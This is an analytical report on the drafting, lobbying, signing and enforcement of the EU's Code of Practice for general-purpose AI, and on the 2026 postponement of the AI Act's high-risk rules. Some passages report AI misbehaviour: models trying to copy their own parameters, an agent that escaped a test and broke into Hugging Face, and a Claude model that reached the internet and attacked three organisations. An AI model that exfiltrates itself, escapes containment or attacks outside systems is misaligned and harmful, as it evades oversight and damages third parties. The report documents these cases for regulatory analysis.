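A thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. In the first draft, the chairs left open which security standards should apply. The second draft prescribed specific measures, which participants found too rigid. The third let companies choose their own measures but required them to reach at least level 3 on a security scale published by RAND, an American research organisation. The aim was to stop well-resourced criminals and disloyal insiders. Companies that expected stronger attackers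 had to work towards level 4, though the chairs noted in an example that the necessary measures did not exist yet.

Samwald and colleagues replaced the named security level with a description of the attacker. Each company sets its own security goal, but the goal must include protection against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves, and against outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An appendix lists security measures, and a company that departs from them must show that its alternative achieves the same objective.

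For most purposes, the final code's security requirement is about as strict as the third draft's, and it will not go out of date if RAND revises its scale. It is less firm about foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more than €1 million. A company must protect its models against these services only if the company itself expects them to attack.

The final text also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose parameters are already public. A thief would gain very little by stealing such a model, so the exemption adds almost no risk when a company uses it. But it covers more models each time another developer publishes the parameters of a model more capable than those already public, without any change to the Code.

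## Why the code changed, and what the ten-week delay did

The AI Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the European Parliament's research service reported that it was not (EPRS, 2025). The Commission published the Code on 10 July, ten weeks late. The duties it explains still began on 2 August, so companies had 23 days to read the final version instead of three months.

The missed deadline cannot explain most of the changes between the drafts. By March the chairs had shortened the list of risks, dropped the performance indicators and made publication conditional. The extra ten weeks could have affected only the changes made after the third draft, which are the hardest to study because the drafters published no text between 11 March and 10 July.

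### Who took part

The AI Office chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial stake. A consultation before the first draft drew 427 submissions. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), around 1,000 stakeholders then took part, including observers from governments. They could comment on each draft in writing and attend meetings of four working groups, three of which dealt with safety. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

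The chairs published the second draft only five weeks after the first. They warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that some passages might be unchanged because they had not got to them yet. In March they wrote that they would need more time to consult and deliberate. Nine months was a short time for this much work, which is an ordinary explanation for the delay.

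The pace also affected who could keep up. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical difficulty to be barriers. Many charities had one or two people following the whole process, while a large company could assign several specialists to a new draft.

### The charge of privileged access

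At the end of April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving technology companies better access than everyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on lobbying papers and on interviews, some of them anonymous. It reports that fifteen US companies were invited to the provider workshops, nearly half of all invitees. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources told the two groups that participants never received the promised minutes.

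In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups asked for their own workshop and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told the groups at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

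Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. That was true of the number of organisations, but a workshop with the chairs gives a company a chance to answer objections, which a written comment does not. Only the developers know whether a proposed test is feasible, which is a good reason to hold such workshops but doesn't explain why other participants did not get the minutes. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

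The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the groups planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman. Wavestone's tie to Microsoft is weaker evidence of influence on the text, because insiders interviewed by the groups said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

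The process became less open towards the end. After comments closed on 30 March, the chairs worked on the final version in private. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* alleges that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. If so, they could object to wording that the other participants had never seen and so could not defend.

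### Pressure from the US government

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI. The same month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. Euronews (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April to oppose the Code. In the letter, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act.

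Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had by then promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". In March, *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025) described the debate as overshadowed by conflicting interests and growing political pressure.

The Commission did not pause the duties for GPAI models, so the US government failed to get its largest request. It is harder to judge how US pressure affected the code's wording, because no public document links a particular change to it. The April letter came too late to explain the cuts in the third draft, but the February threats came early enough to have influenced them.

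### Microsoft's demands, one by one

A better way to study influence is to compare what a company asked for with what it got. Germany's lobby register publishes papers that lobbyists send to the federal government, and two of them contain detailed requests about the Code. Neither paper names its author, but both are listed in Microsoft's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), the register entry for the company's German subsidiary. Microsoft sent *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025 and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* on 8 April.

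The papers contain thirteen specific demands about the safety of frontier models, counting repeated demands once. The table leaves out copyright, general documentation and broad appeals for a simpler text. "Partly" means that the final text moved towards Microsoft's position or adopted part of its request.

| Microsoft's demand | Paper | Third draft, March | Final text, July | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
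| No fixed share of engineering hours | February | None | None | Yes |
| No early adequacy assessment of each model | April | Required | Removed | Yes |
| Tests only in languages the company supports | April | Wider coverage expected | No rule on languages | Yes |
| More flexible security measures | February | Free choice of measures, but a named security level | Listed measures, with equivalent alternatives allowed | Partly |
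| No six-monthly reviews or updates | February | Yearly review; report updates after certain events | Yearly review; six-monthly reports for the most capable models | Partly |
| No set credentials for in-house testers | April | Qualified members required | Expertise required; credentials "indicative" | Partly |
| Free choice of methods for monitoring released models | Both | Some methods compulsory | Most methods optional | Partly |
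| No reporting of near misses | April | Required | Only patterns linked to an actual incident | Partly |
| Optional outside testing before release | April | Compulsory, with exemptions | Compulsory, with exemptions | No |
| Less emphasis on deep access and resources for outside testers | April | Required | Required | No |
| No guaranteed access for outside researchers after release | Both | Companies must support outside assessment | Free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards | No |
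| No duty to consider how products will use the model | Both | Required | Required where foreseeable | No |
| Manipulation removed from the compulsory risks | April | Listed | Listed | No |

The final text met three demands, partly met five and did not meet the other five. Another reader might score some rows differently. Security could count as met, for example, because companies may replace any listed measure with one that achieves the same objective.

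The count also gives every demand equal weight, although some matter more than others. Microsoft's largest success was the removal of the early adequacy assessment, which would have told the AI Office about dangerous models still in training. Microsoft argued that an assessment four weeks after a company's first notification would usually come before training had finished, and so would give a misleading picture of the model. That is a good objection to using the assessment as a safety verdict, but a weaker one to using it as an early warning, which has to arrive before the facts are complete.

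Microsoft also suggested moving the useful parts into other documents, and the final text does some of this. A company must estimate in its Framework when it expects to have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than its existing ones. In its Model Report, it must outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. Neither document provides the AI Office with test results from a model in training.

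Microsoft's largest defeat was on outside testing. It argued that companies should be free to choose between internal and external testing, quoting Recital 114 in the law's preamble, which allows either. It added that there were few qualified testers and no agreed standards for judging their work. The drafters kept the requirement and used an exemption to address the shortage of testers.

#### An argument that worked once

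A third paper in the register, the confidential *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, comes from a group of unnamed providers. They asked the chairs to remove large-scale discrimination from the compulsory risks, arguing that this risk was "not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities" and depended heavily on how others used the model. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had made the same request in identical wording. The third draft removed discrimination from the list.

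In April, Microsoft used almost the same sentence to argue against covering harmful manipulation, and this time the drafters refused. This supports one of the critics' predictions about delay, because another round of drafting gave a company the chance to ask for more. But the drafters evidently did not accept the argument automatically. The argument is also stronger for discrimination, which weaker models can cause too, than for manipulation, where a more capable model may be much more persuasive.

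The unnamed providers called deep access for outside evaluators a "red line" and wanted to prevent evaluators from publishing their results. The final text requires access to a model's internal workings where appropriate before release. It also protects researchers who publish findings about released models, after a waiting period. The providers also opposed a yearly check on whether a company follows its own Framework. The third draft dropped this check, but the final text restored it.

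### What civil society asked for

Civil society groups had fewer detailed demands on the public record. The Ada Lovelace Institute found the third draft diluted but better on outside testing. It expected the Code to serve mainly as a compliance tool for now, because the text largely collected what companies already did or had promised to do.

Two organisations focused on outside testing. The Future of Life Institute, in its entry in the German register, asked for compulsory testing by qualified, independent third parties. interface, a think tank, wanted outside assessment by default, as set out in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025). A company would be exempt only if it had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. The think tank pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers.

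The table adds two concerns about the range of risks, both reported by Corporate Europe Observatory.

| Demand or concern | Raised by | Final text | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside testing | Future of Life Institute | Compulsory, with exemptions | Yes |
| Exemption only after a failed four-week search | Soder and Oueslati | A 20-business-day search as an example; a second exemption for similarly safe models | Partly |
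| Compulsory measures on rights abuses, privacy and child abuse material | Several groups, in an open letter | Companies must consider these risks, but fully assess only those that qualify as systemic | Partly |
| Protection against propaganda and false information | Reporters Without Borders | Covers large-scale deliberate manipulation, but does not list ordinary errors as a risk of their own | Partly |
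| Stronger sharing of information before release | Ada Lovelace Institute | Early assessment removed | No |
| Stronger protection for whistleblowers | Ada Lovelace Institute | Promise not to retaliate reduced to an example | No |

Of civil society's six demands, one was met, three were partly met and two were refused. Six demands from a handful of statements are too few for a fair comparison with Microsoft's thirteen. The points on which the two sides wanted opposite things are more informative. Civil society mostly won on outside testing, while the companies won on discrimination and on early information about models in training.

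The final text's search period is close to what interface proposed. The third draft suggested advertising for at least two weeks, while the final text's example is a public call lasting 20 business days, or four weeks. Neither this change nor the removal of the adequacy assessment proves that the drafters took the idea from interface or Microsoft, respectively. They may have made either change for their own reasons.

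### Law, learning and signatures

The chairs responsible for the safety chapter attributed the result partly to the law. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and "dealing with challenging legal constraints". They still considered it the best framework of its kind in the world. They didn't say which changes the law had forced on them, but they said legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited. They asked the AI Office to set up a reporting channel that would give whistleblowers the same rights as the national channels.

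Legal limits explain some of the losses well, such as the weaker commitment to publish safety documents. Similarly, Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents but does not mention near misses. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, said on the day of publication that the Code was simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts, though it still wanted less paperwork. But the law cannot be the whole explanation, because the drafters kept compulsory outside testing despite Recital 114.

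The drafters seem to have made some changes because they learned more, such as removing the engineering-hours indicator and defining a rigorous test more clearly. According to ACM's *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they adopted several proposals from ACM's European policy committee, a group of computing specialists. Outside testing also had expert support in a survey described in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), where between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective.

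A company may now send its Model Report up to 15 business days late. The reason given in the final text is "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". Learning does not explain this concession to companies' release schedules, which makes most sense as part of an effort to persuade them to sign.

The Code is voluntary, so the drafters needed companies to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on whether it would take part. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

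The companies' bargaining power was also limited, because Article 55 would bind them from August whether or not they signed. A company that refused to sign would have to show the AI Office another adequate way of complying. Both sides therefore had something to lose if the talks failed. Their bargaining probably explains the mixed result better than the law or learning alone, although all three influenced the text.

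The companies also seem to have done better on points that drew less public attention. Soder and Oueslati called outside testing arguably the most contentious measure in the process, and the companies lost on it. They did better on the early adequacy assessment, a technical measure that few people outside the process had heard of. One example of each is weak evidence, but it fits the history of the GDPR, where companies lost ground once newspapers took an interest.

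### The last ten weeks

The third draft came out almost a month late, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. By early June, Euronews reported that the Commission expected the final text before August. Companies kept lobbying in the meantime. In a joint statement published in May by EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, they asked policymakers to put innovation and simplification first. In June, Microsoft sent the German economy ministry two more papers on the AI Act.

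The text lost some requirements during this period, as critics of delay would expect. The final version dropped the early assessment, the promise to whistleblowers, the publication of full Frameworks and the prompt delivery of Model Reports. But other requirements came back or grew stronger. Companies must again check whether they follow their own Frameworks and update their most important reports every six months. They can no longer release a model whose risks they consider unacceptable, and outside researchers have better access after release. Of the ten demands in Microsoft's April paper, the final text met two, partly met three and did not meet five.

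Nobody outside the process can say which of these changes the drafters made after 2 May. Seventeen weeks passed between the last public draft and the final text, and the drafters would have had seven of those even if they had met the deadline. They might have removed the adequacy assessment in April, a few days after Microsoft asked, or in July. The Commission could answer much of this by releasing the draft as it stood on 2 May and the comments that companies and governments sent afterwards.

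Only two effects clearly come from the delay itself. Companies lost about ten weeks of preparation, which matters more for a newcomer than for a few large developers who had followed the drafting closely. The exemption for similarly safe models also became slightly wider, because its cut-off date moved with the publication date.

The August date probably limited what further delay could achieve. Every week of argument left companies less time to prepare for duties that would start anyway, so by July they too had a reason to want a finished text. If legislators had granted the two-year pause that business leaders requested on 3 July, a company unhappy with the Code could have kept negotiating with little risk of running short of time to prepare.

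## Duties without penalties: the code's first year and after

The Act's safety duties applied to new frontier models from 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office could not fine a company that ignored them, or even force it to answer questions. The duties did not change during that year.

### The case for a year without fines

The AI Office wanted to talk to companies before punishing them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and a provider discuss how the provider assesses and reduces systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) similarly explains that the grace period exists because providers need time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards.

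The argument for delaying penalties is reasonable, because companies had only just received the final Code and the AI Office had never supervised a frontier model. Companies that don't fear a fine may also be more willing to send the engineers who know which tests went badly to meetings, instead of lawyers.

But talks like these depend on the company's goodwill. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that companies would have to comply with requests for information and access to models only from August 2026. Until then, the companies with the weakest safety work had the most reason to share little.

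Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Companies replace frontier models quickly, but the extension may also cover some of the replacements, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider later develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as the same model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the passage in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A version released in 2026 might therefore still count as an old model if the company built it on the training run behind a model it sold in June 2025.

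### Who signed

About 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Most of the 21 don't build frontier models, so the safety chapter matters for only a few of them.

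Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not listed as signatories. Article 55 still binds any of these companies that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

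The European Commission promised signatories that it would focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, which makes the Commission's questions easier to predict. This promise was of little use to them in the first year because there was no enforcement.

### How developers changed their Frameworks

Many frontier developers publish their Frameworks, so outsiders can compare one version with the next. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers, covering 710 individual commitments. Zhu sorted the changes by whether the company had tightened, loosened, removed or added a commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted only changes that altered something important, such as what the commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company or what would trigger it. Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the company's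 own account of the revision would have learned about each change.

The companies changed 306 existing commitments, loosening, removing or moving 230 of them (75%), and added 173 new ones. For eight of the twelve revisions, the company published some account of its changes. Those accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the changes, and they left out 30% of the changes entirely, even in general terms. Companies were less open about loosening commitments, failing to clearly identify 70% of those changes, compared with 52% of the changes that tightened commitments.

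These figures need some caution because Anthropic's Claude models did much of the sorting, and no second person checked it independently. When two other Claude models sorted a sample of fifty commitments, they mostly agreed with Zhu on the direction of change but agreed less on how clearly the company had disclosed it. Some of the revisions also predate the Code, so the table shows only the six from 2026.

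| Developer | Signed the safety chapter | Loosened, removed or moved | Tightened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | Yes | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Meta | No | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Naver | No | 11 | 4 | 9 |

Across the four signatories, 77% of changes to existing commitments loosened, removed or moved them. Anthropic accounts for much of this, and without it the share was 62%. Meta, which had refused to sign, tightened slightly more commitments than it loosened and added more than any other company. Across all six revisions, the share was 72%, compared with 78% in earlier revisions. That difference is too small to show that the Code improved Frameworks, but it doesn't show that they got worse faster either.

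The counts weight every change equally, so it also matters what the changes were. Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards, and did not mention this in its account of the revision. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It removed the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its levels. Without a number, it is harder to show that a model has reached the level.

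A public Framework also doesn't always include all of a company's commitments. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, so it did not necessarily abandon them. But it has withdrawn three earlier versions of that document, and outsiders can't check how the document changed. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office a changelog with every update that explains how and why the Framework changed. xAI published no account of any of its revisions, though it may have sent one to the AI Office.

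Zhu proposes that companies list every important change and its direction. The AI Office could make such a list itself, because it already receives each new version.

### Outside testing and Model Reports

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight developers with the Code's requirements. It examined one model from each company, using public documents and the companies' survey answers, and described its findings on this indicator without giving scores.

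All four developers that had signed the safety chapter (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) reported some outside testing. Of the four that hadn't signed, Z.ai also reported some, but the institute found no mention of any for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Code probably doesn't explain this gap, since Google and xAI had released the models in question before the duties began.

The four signatories gave outsiders very different conditions:

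- OpenAI named nine organisations that had tested GPT-5, including the British and American government institutes, and gave at least one of them a version without safety training. No tester had continuous access for more than three weeks, and testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish what they found before release. OpenAI's own staff were already using the model widely before the tests finished.
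- Anthropic named two outside testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Both looked at whether the model might deceive people or act against its developer's wishes.
- Google DeepMind did not name its testers. It gave them up to five weeks, and its own experts rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports.
- xAI did not name its testers either, but reported giving them more than five weeks and a version without safety training.

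The Code requires outsiders to assess every systemic risk unless an exemption applies. The testing Anthropic described for this model covered only some of these risks, although the company may have relied on an exemption for the rest. xAI gave testers access for a long time, but judging whether that was as generous as it looks requires knowing who the testers were and what they tested.

The quality of Model Reports is even harder for outsiders to judge, because companies only have to send the full reports to the AI Office. The main public evidence of their quality is therefore what officials do after reading them.

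### What the AI Office built

The Commission published its guidelines for providers of GPAI models in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, as EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports. It also issued a template for the summary of training data that every provider must publish. During the grace period, it gave much of its guidance in private talks and in meetings with signatories.

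CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a meeting on 17 July 2026 that dealt partly with "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released something unsafe. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional cases and with safeguards. This is useful guidance on a serious loophole, but it came almost a year into the code, and the meeting summary does not define an exceptional case.

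Much of the visible preparation for enforcement came in the last ten weeks. The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel, sixty independent experts who advise the AI Office, on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It adopted the rules for inspecting models on 20 July, and they took effect on 10 August, eight days after the inspection powers did. A longer grace period might only have delayed this work.

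The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) makes Article 55 much more enforceable on paper than it was in 2025. Officials can demand a model's source code and parameters, and at least as much access as the company's employees have. They can make the company switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. When they appoint an outside expert, they must consider whether the expert had a contract with any provider in the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, they can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

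The AI Office still has few people to use its enforcement powers. It had 145 staff in July, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise GPAI models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

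Some guidance was still missing in October 2026. Standards for general-purpose AI had not yet been requested, so the Code remained the only detailed official account of how to comply with Article 55. The European Commission calls its thinking on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, "only preliminary", but it points to parts of the Code that already cover a model's autonomy.

Outsiders supplied some of the practical help. METR published a sample Framework in August 2025 and revised it in November, marking which passages came from the Code and which from California law. A company could adapt it in a few days. But the Code requires Frameworks to be state of the art, and METR warned that it did not consider its sample to meet that standard.

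### What happened during the year

AI developers continued their work while the AI Office was still preparing. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed politicians because of its skill at cyberattacks. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of Parliament, asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on such models. The AI Office could not yet demand access to Mythos, though Anthropic voluntarily offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

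In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Soares describes it as the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation on its own. Nobody had reported anything like it when the duties began a year earlier. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

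Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. If Benifei is right, the reporting system failed in its first major case, although lawyers disagree about whether the law covers incidents during testing.

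The two incidents show how much can change in a year without penalties. A company that feared a fine might have made the same mistakes, so we can't conclude from them that the grace period caused any harm. If frontier models change so quickly that the Code needs replacing after three years, the grace period will have covered a third of the time it was in use.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began using its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that more than thirty companies received requests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, calls the supervision before August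 "very cooperative" and thinks the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

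By 9 October the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. This is the clearest sign of what the powers added, because during the grace period officials who received an inadequate answer could only ask again.

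In November the Commission asked for more detail, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not announced a fine or a formal investigation of either company by then.

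An investigation would face at least one serious legal obstacle. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Hugging Face breach also took place before the Commission could fine anyone, so OpenAI could argue that a penalty must rest on what it did after 2 August.

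A grace period delays fines, but it also delays finding problems in the rules. Officials might have found the problem with the research exemption a year earlier if they had been able to demand answers then.

Political pressure could also limit what the AI Office does. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. A later open letter, which Uuk summarises, pointed out that the strictest duties still rely on companies' own declarations and called for the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power.

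The Commission does not appear to have started revising the Code. When the Code came out, the Future of Life Institute proposed reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review in July 2027. The AI Office can clarify the text in the meantime, as it did with marginal-risk clauses, but new commitments would need a revision that companies agree to sign.

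## The 2026 postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules

Companies that sell high-risk AI systems were supposed to start meeting the Act's strictest requirements on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its powers over frontier models. A few weeks before that date, Parliament and the Council postponed the requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, for which the original date was August 2027.

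The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, as Euronews reported that day. Members of the European Parliament voted on their amendments on 26 March, according to the European Parliament (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators then expected a deal in late April, but needed longer because they disagreed about the regulated products in Annex I. European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the date the law was adopted, but the Official Journal text by the European Parliament and Council records Parliament's vote on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

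The postponement did not have to come so close to the August deadline. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025) pointed out that the Commission could have proposed a short bill that changed only the dates, which might have passed in a couple of months. The EU had postponed its sustainability laws this way earlier in 2025. The Commission instead put the new dates into a broader bill. If Parliament and the Council had not passed all of it by August, the old duties would have started to apply and then stopped a few months later. Anyone who objected to another part of the bill therefore had to weigh that objection against the confusion a delay would cause.

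### Why the standards were late

Legislators said they postponed the rules mainly because the standards and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

The standards were late partly because the Commission had set an unusually short deadline. It requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, less than two years later. The average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At that pace, the AI standards would be ready in May 2029, after both new start dates. The standards bodies missed the April deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

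In October 2025, when the high-risk duties were still due to apply in August 2026, CEN and CENELEC shortened their process for approving standards. Normally, national members comment on a draft in a public enquiry, the drafters revise it, and the members hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft could now skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well, and that comments would wait for the next version. The aim was to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. The approaching deadline sped up the work, but it also meant that a standard could be published with faults reviewers had already pointed out.

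Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reports that the Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and that several member states had not yet named their enforcement bodies. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a draft of the guidelines was out by mid-June, less than two months before the original start date. Companies need the guidelines because a standard is useful to them only once they know whether the rules cover their products.

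Caroli considers the missing authorities a more serious problem than the late standards. Standards are voluntary, so companies can show compliance in other ways, but nobody can enforce the duties in a country without an authority. The standards bodies got most of the public blame for the delay, although national governments were responsible for the part caused by missing authorities.

### The standards still to come

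By October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard, EN 18286. It covers a company's quality management system, meaning the procedures and records it uses to develop and maintain its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard mainly to Article 17 of the Act. According to the European Commission's revised request of 2025, the requirements for the AI system itself are in Articles 9 to 15. The standards devoted to those articles were still unfinished in October 2026.

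Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists the standards still under development in July 2026. They include standards for risk management, dataset quality, bias, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. A company that sells hiring software can therefore follow an official standard for organising its work, but not yet one for managing bias in the software.

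The timeline for EN 18286 suggests roughly how long the other standards will take. Its public enquiry began in late 2025, the standards bodies approved the text in June 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect in October, about three months after publication. If the other standards appear by the end of 2026 and the Commission again takes three months, companies will be able to rely on them from about the end of March 2027, eight months before the duties for listed uses begin. ESMA considered a slightly longer gap too short for the most complex systems under MiFID II. If the standards slip by another eight months, companies will have almost no time to use them before the duties begin, the same problem they faced in August 2026.

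### A conditional start or fixed dates

The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start after it decided that standards and other support were ready. They would apply six months after that decision for listed uses and a year after it for regulated products. If the Commission never made the decision, they would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the two dates.

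The law therefore uses the latest dates that the Commission had proposed, with no option to start earlier. This probably makes little difference in practice. If the standards are ready at the end of March 2027, the duties for listed uses could have started after six months' notice, at about the end of September, which is two months before the date now set. The duties for products could have started four months earlier than they now will. To start the listed uses a year early, in December 2026, the Commission would have had to declare the standards ready in June 2026, when the standards bodies were only approving the first one.

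The condition also gave companies a reason to slow down the drafting of the standards. Caroli wrote that if she were a company, she would do her best to delay them further. Many of the experts who draft the standards work for companies. An expert whose employer wanted more time could ask for another round of comments without openly opposing the law, and few outsiders would notice.

A company would not have wanted the standards to fail, because following them is the easiest way to show compliance. It would have gained most if they were finished in the summer of 2027. By then the Commission could no longer have brought forward the date when the rules apply to listed uses, but the company would still have had a few months to use the standards. There is no evidence that anyone planned this, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) said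 the Commission's package was not expected to affect the drafting significantly.

With a fixed date, a company gains nothing by prolonging the argument over the standard, because its duties start whether or not the standard is finished. Each extra month of argument leaves it less time to prepare, as it did for companies negotiating the Code in July 2025. A fixed date also lets companies plan better. The adopted law gave them almost seventeen months' notice for listed uses, counted from its signature, while the Commission's design guaranteed only six.

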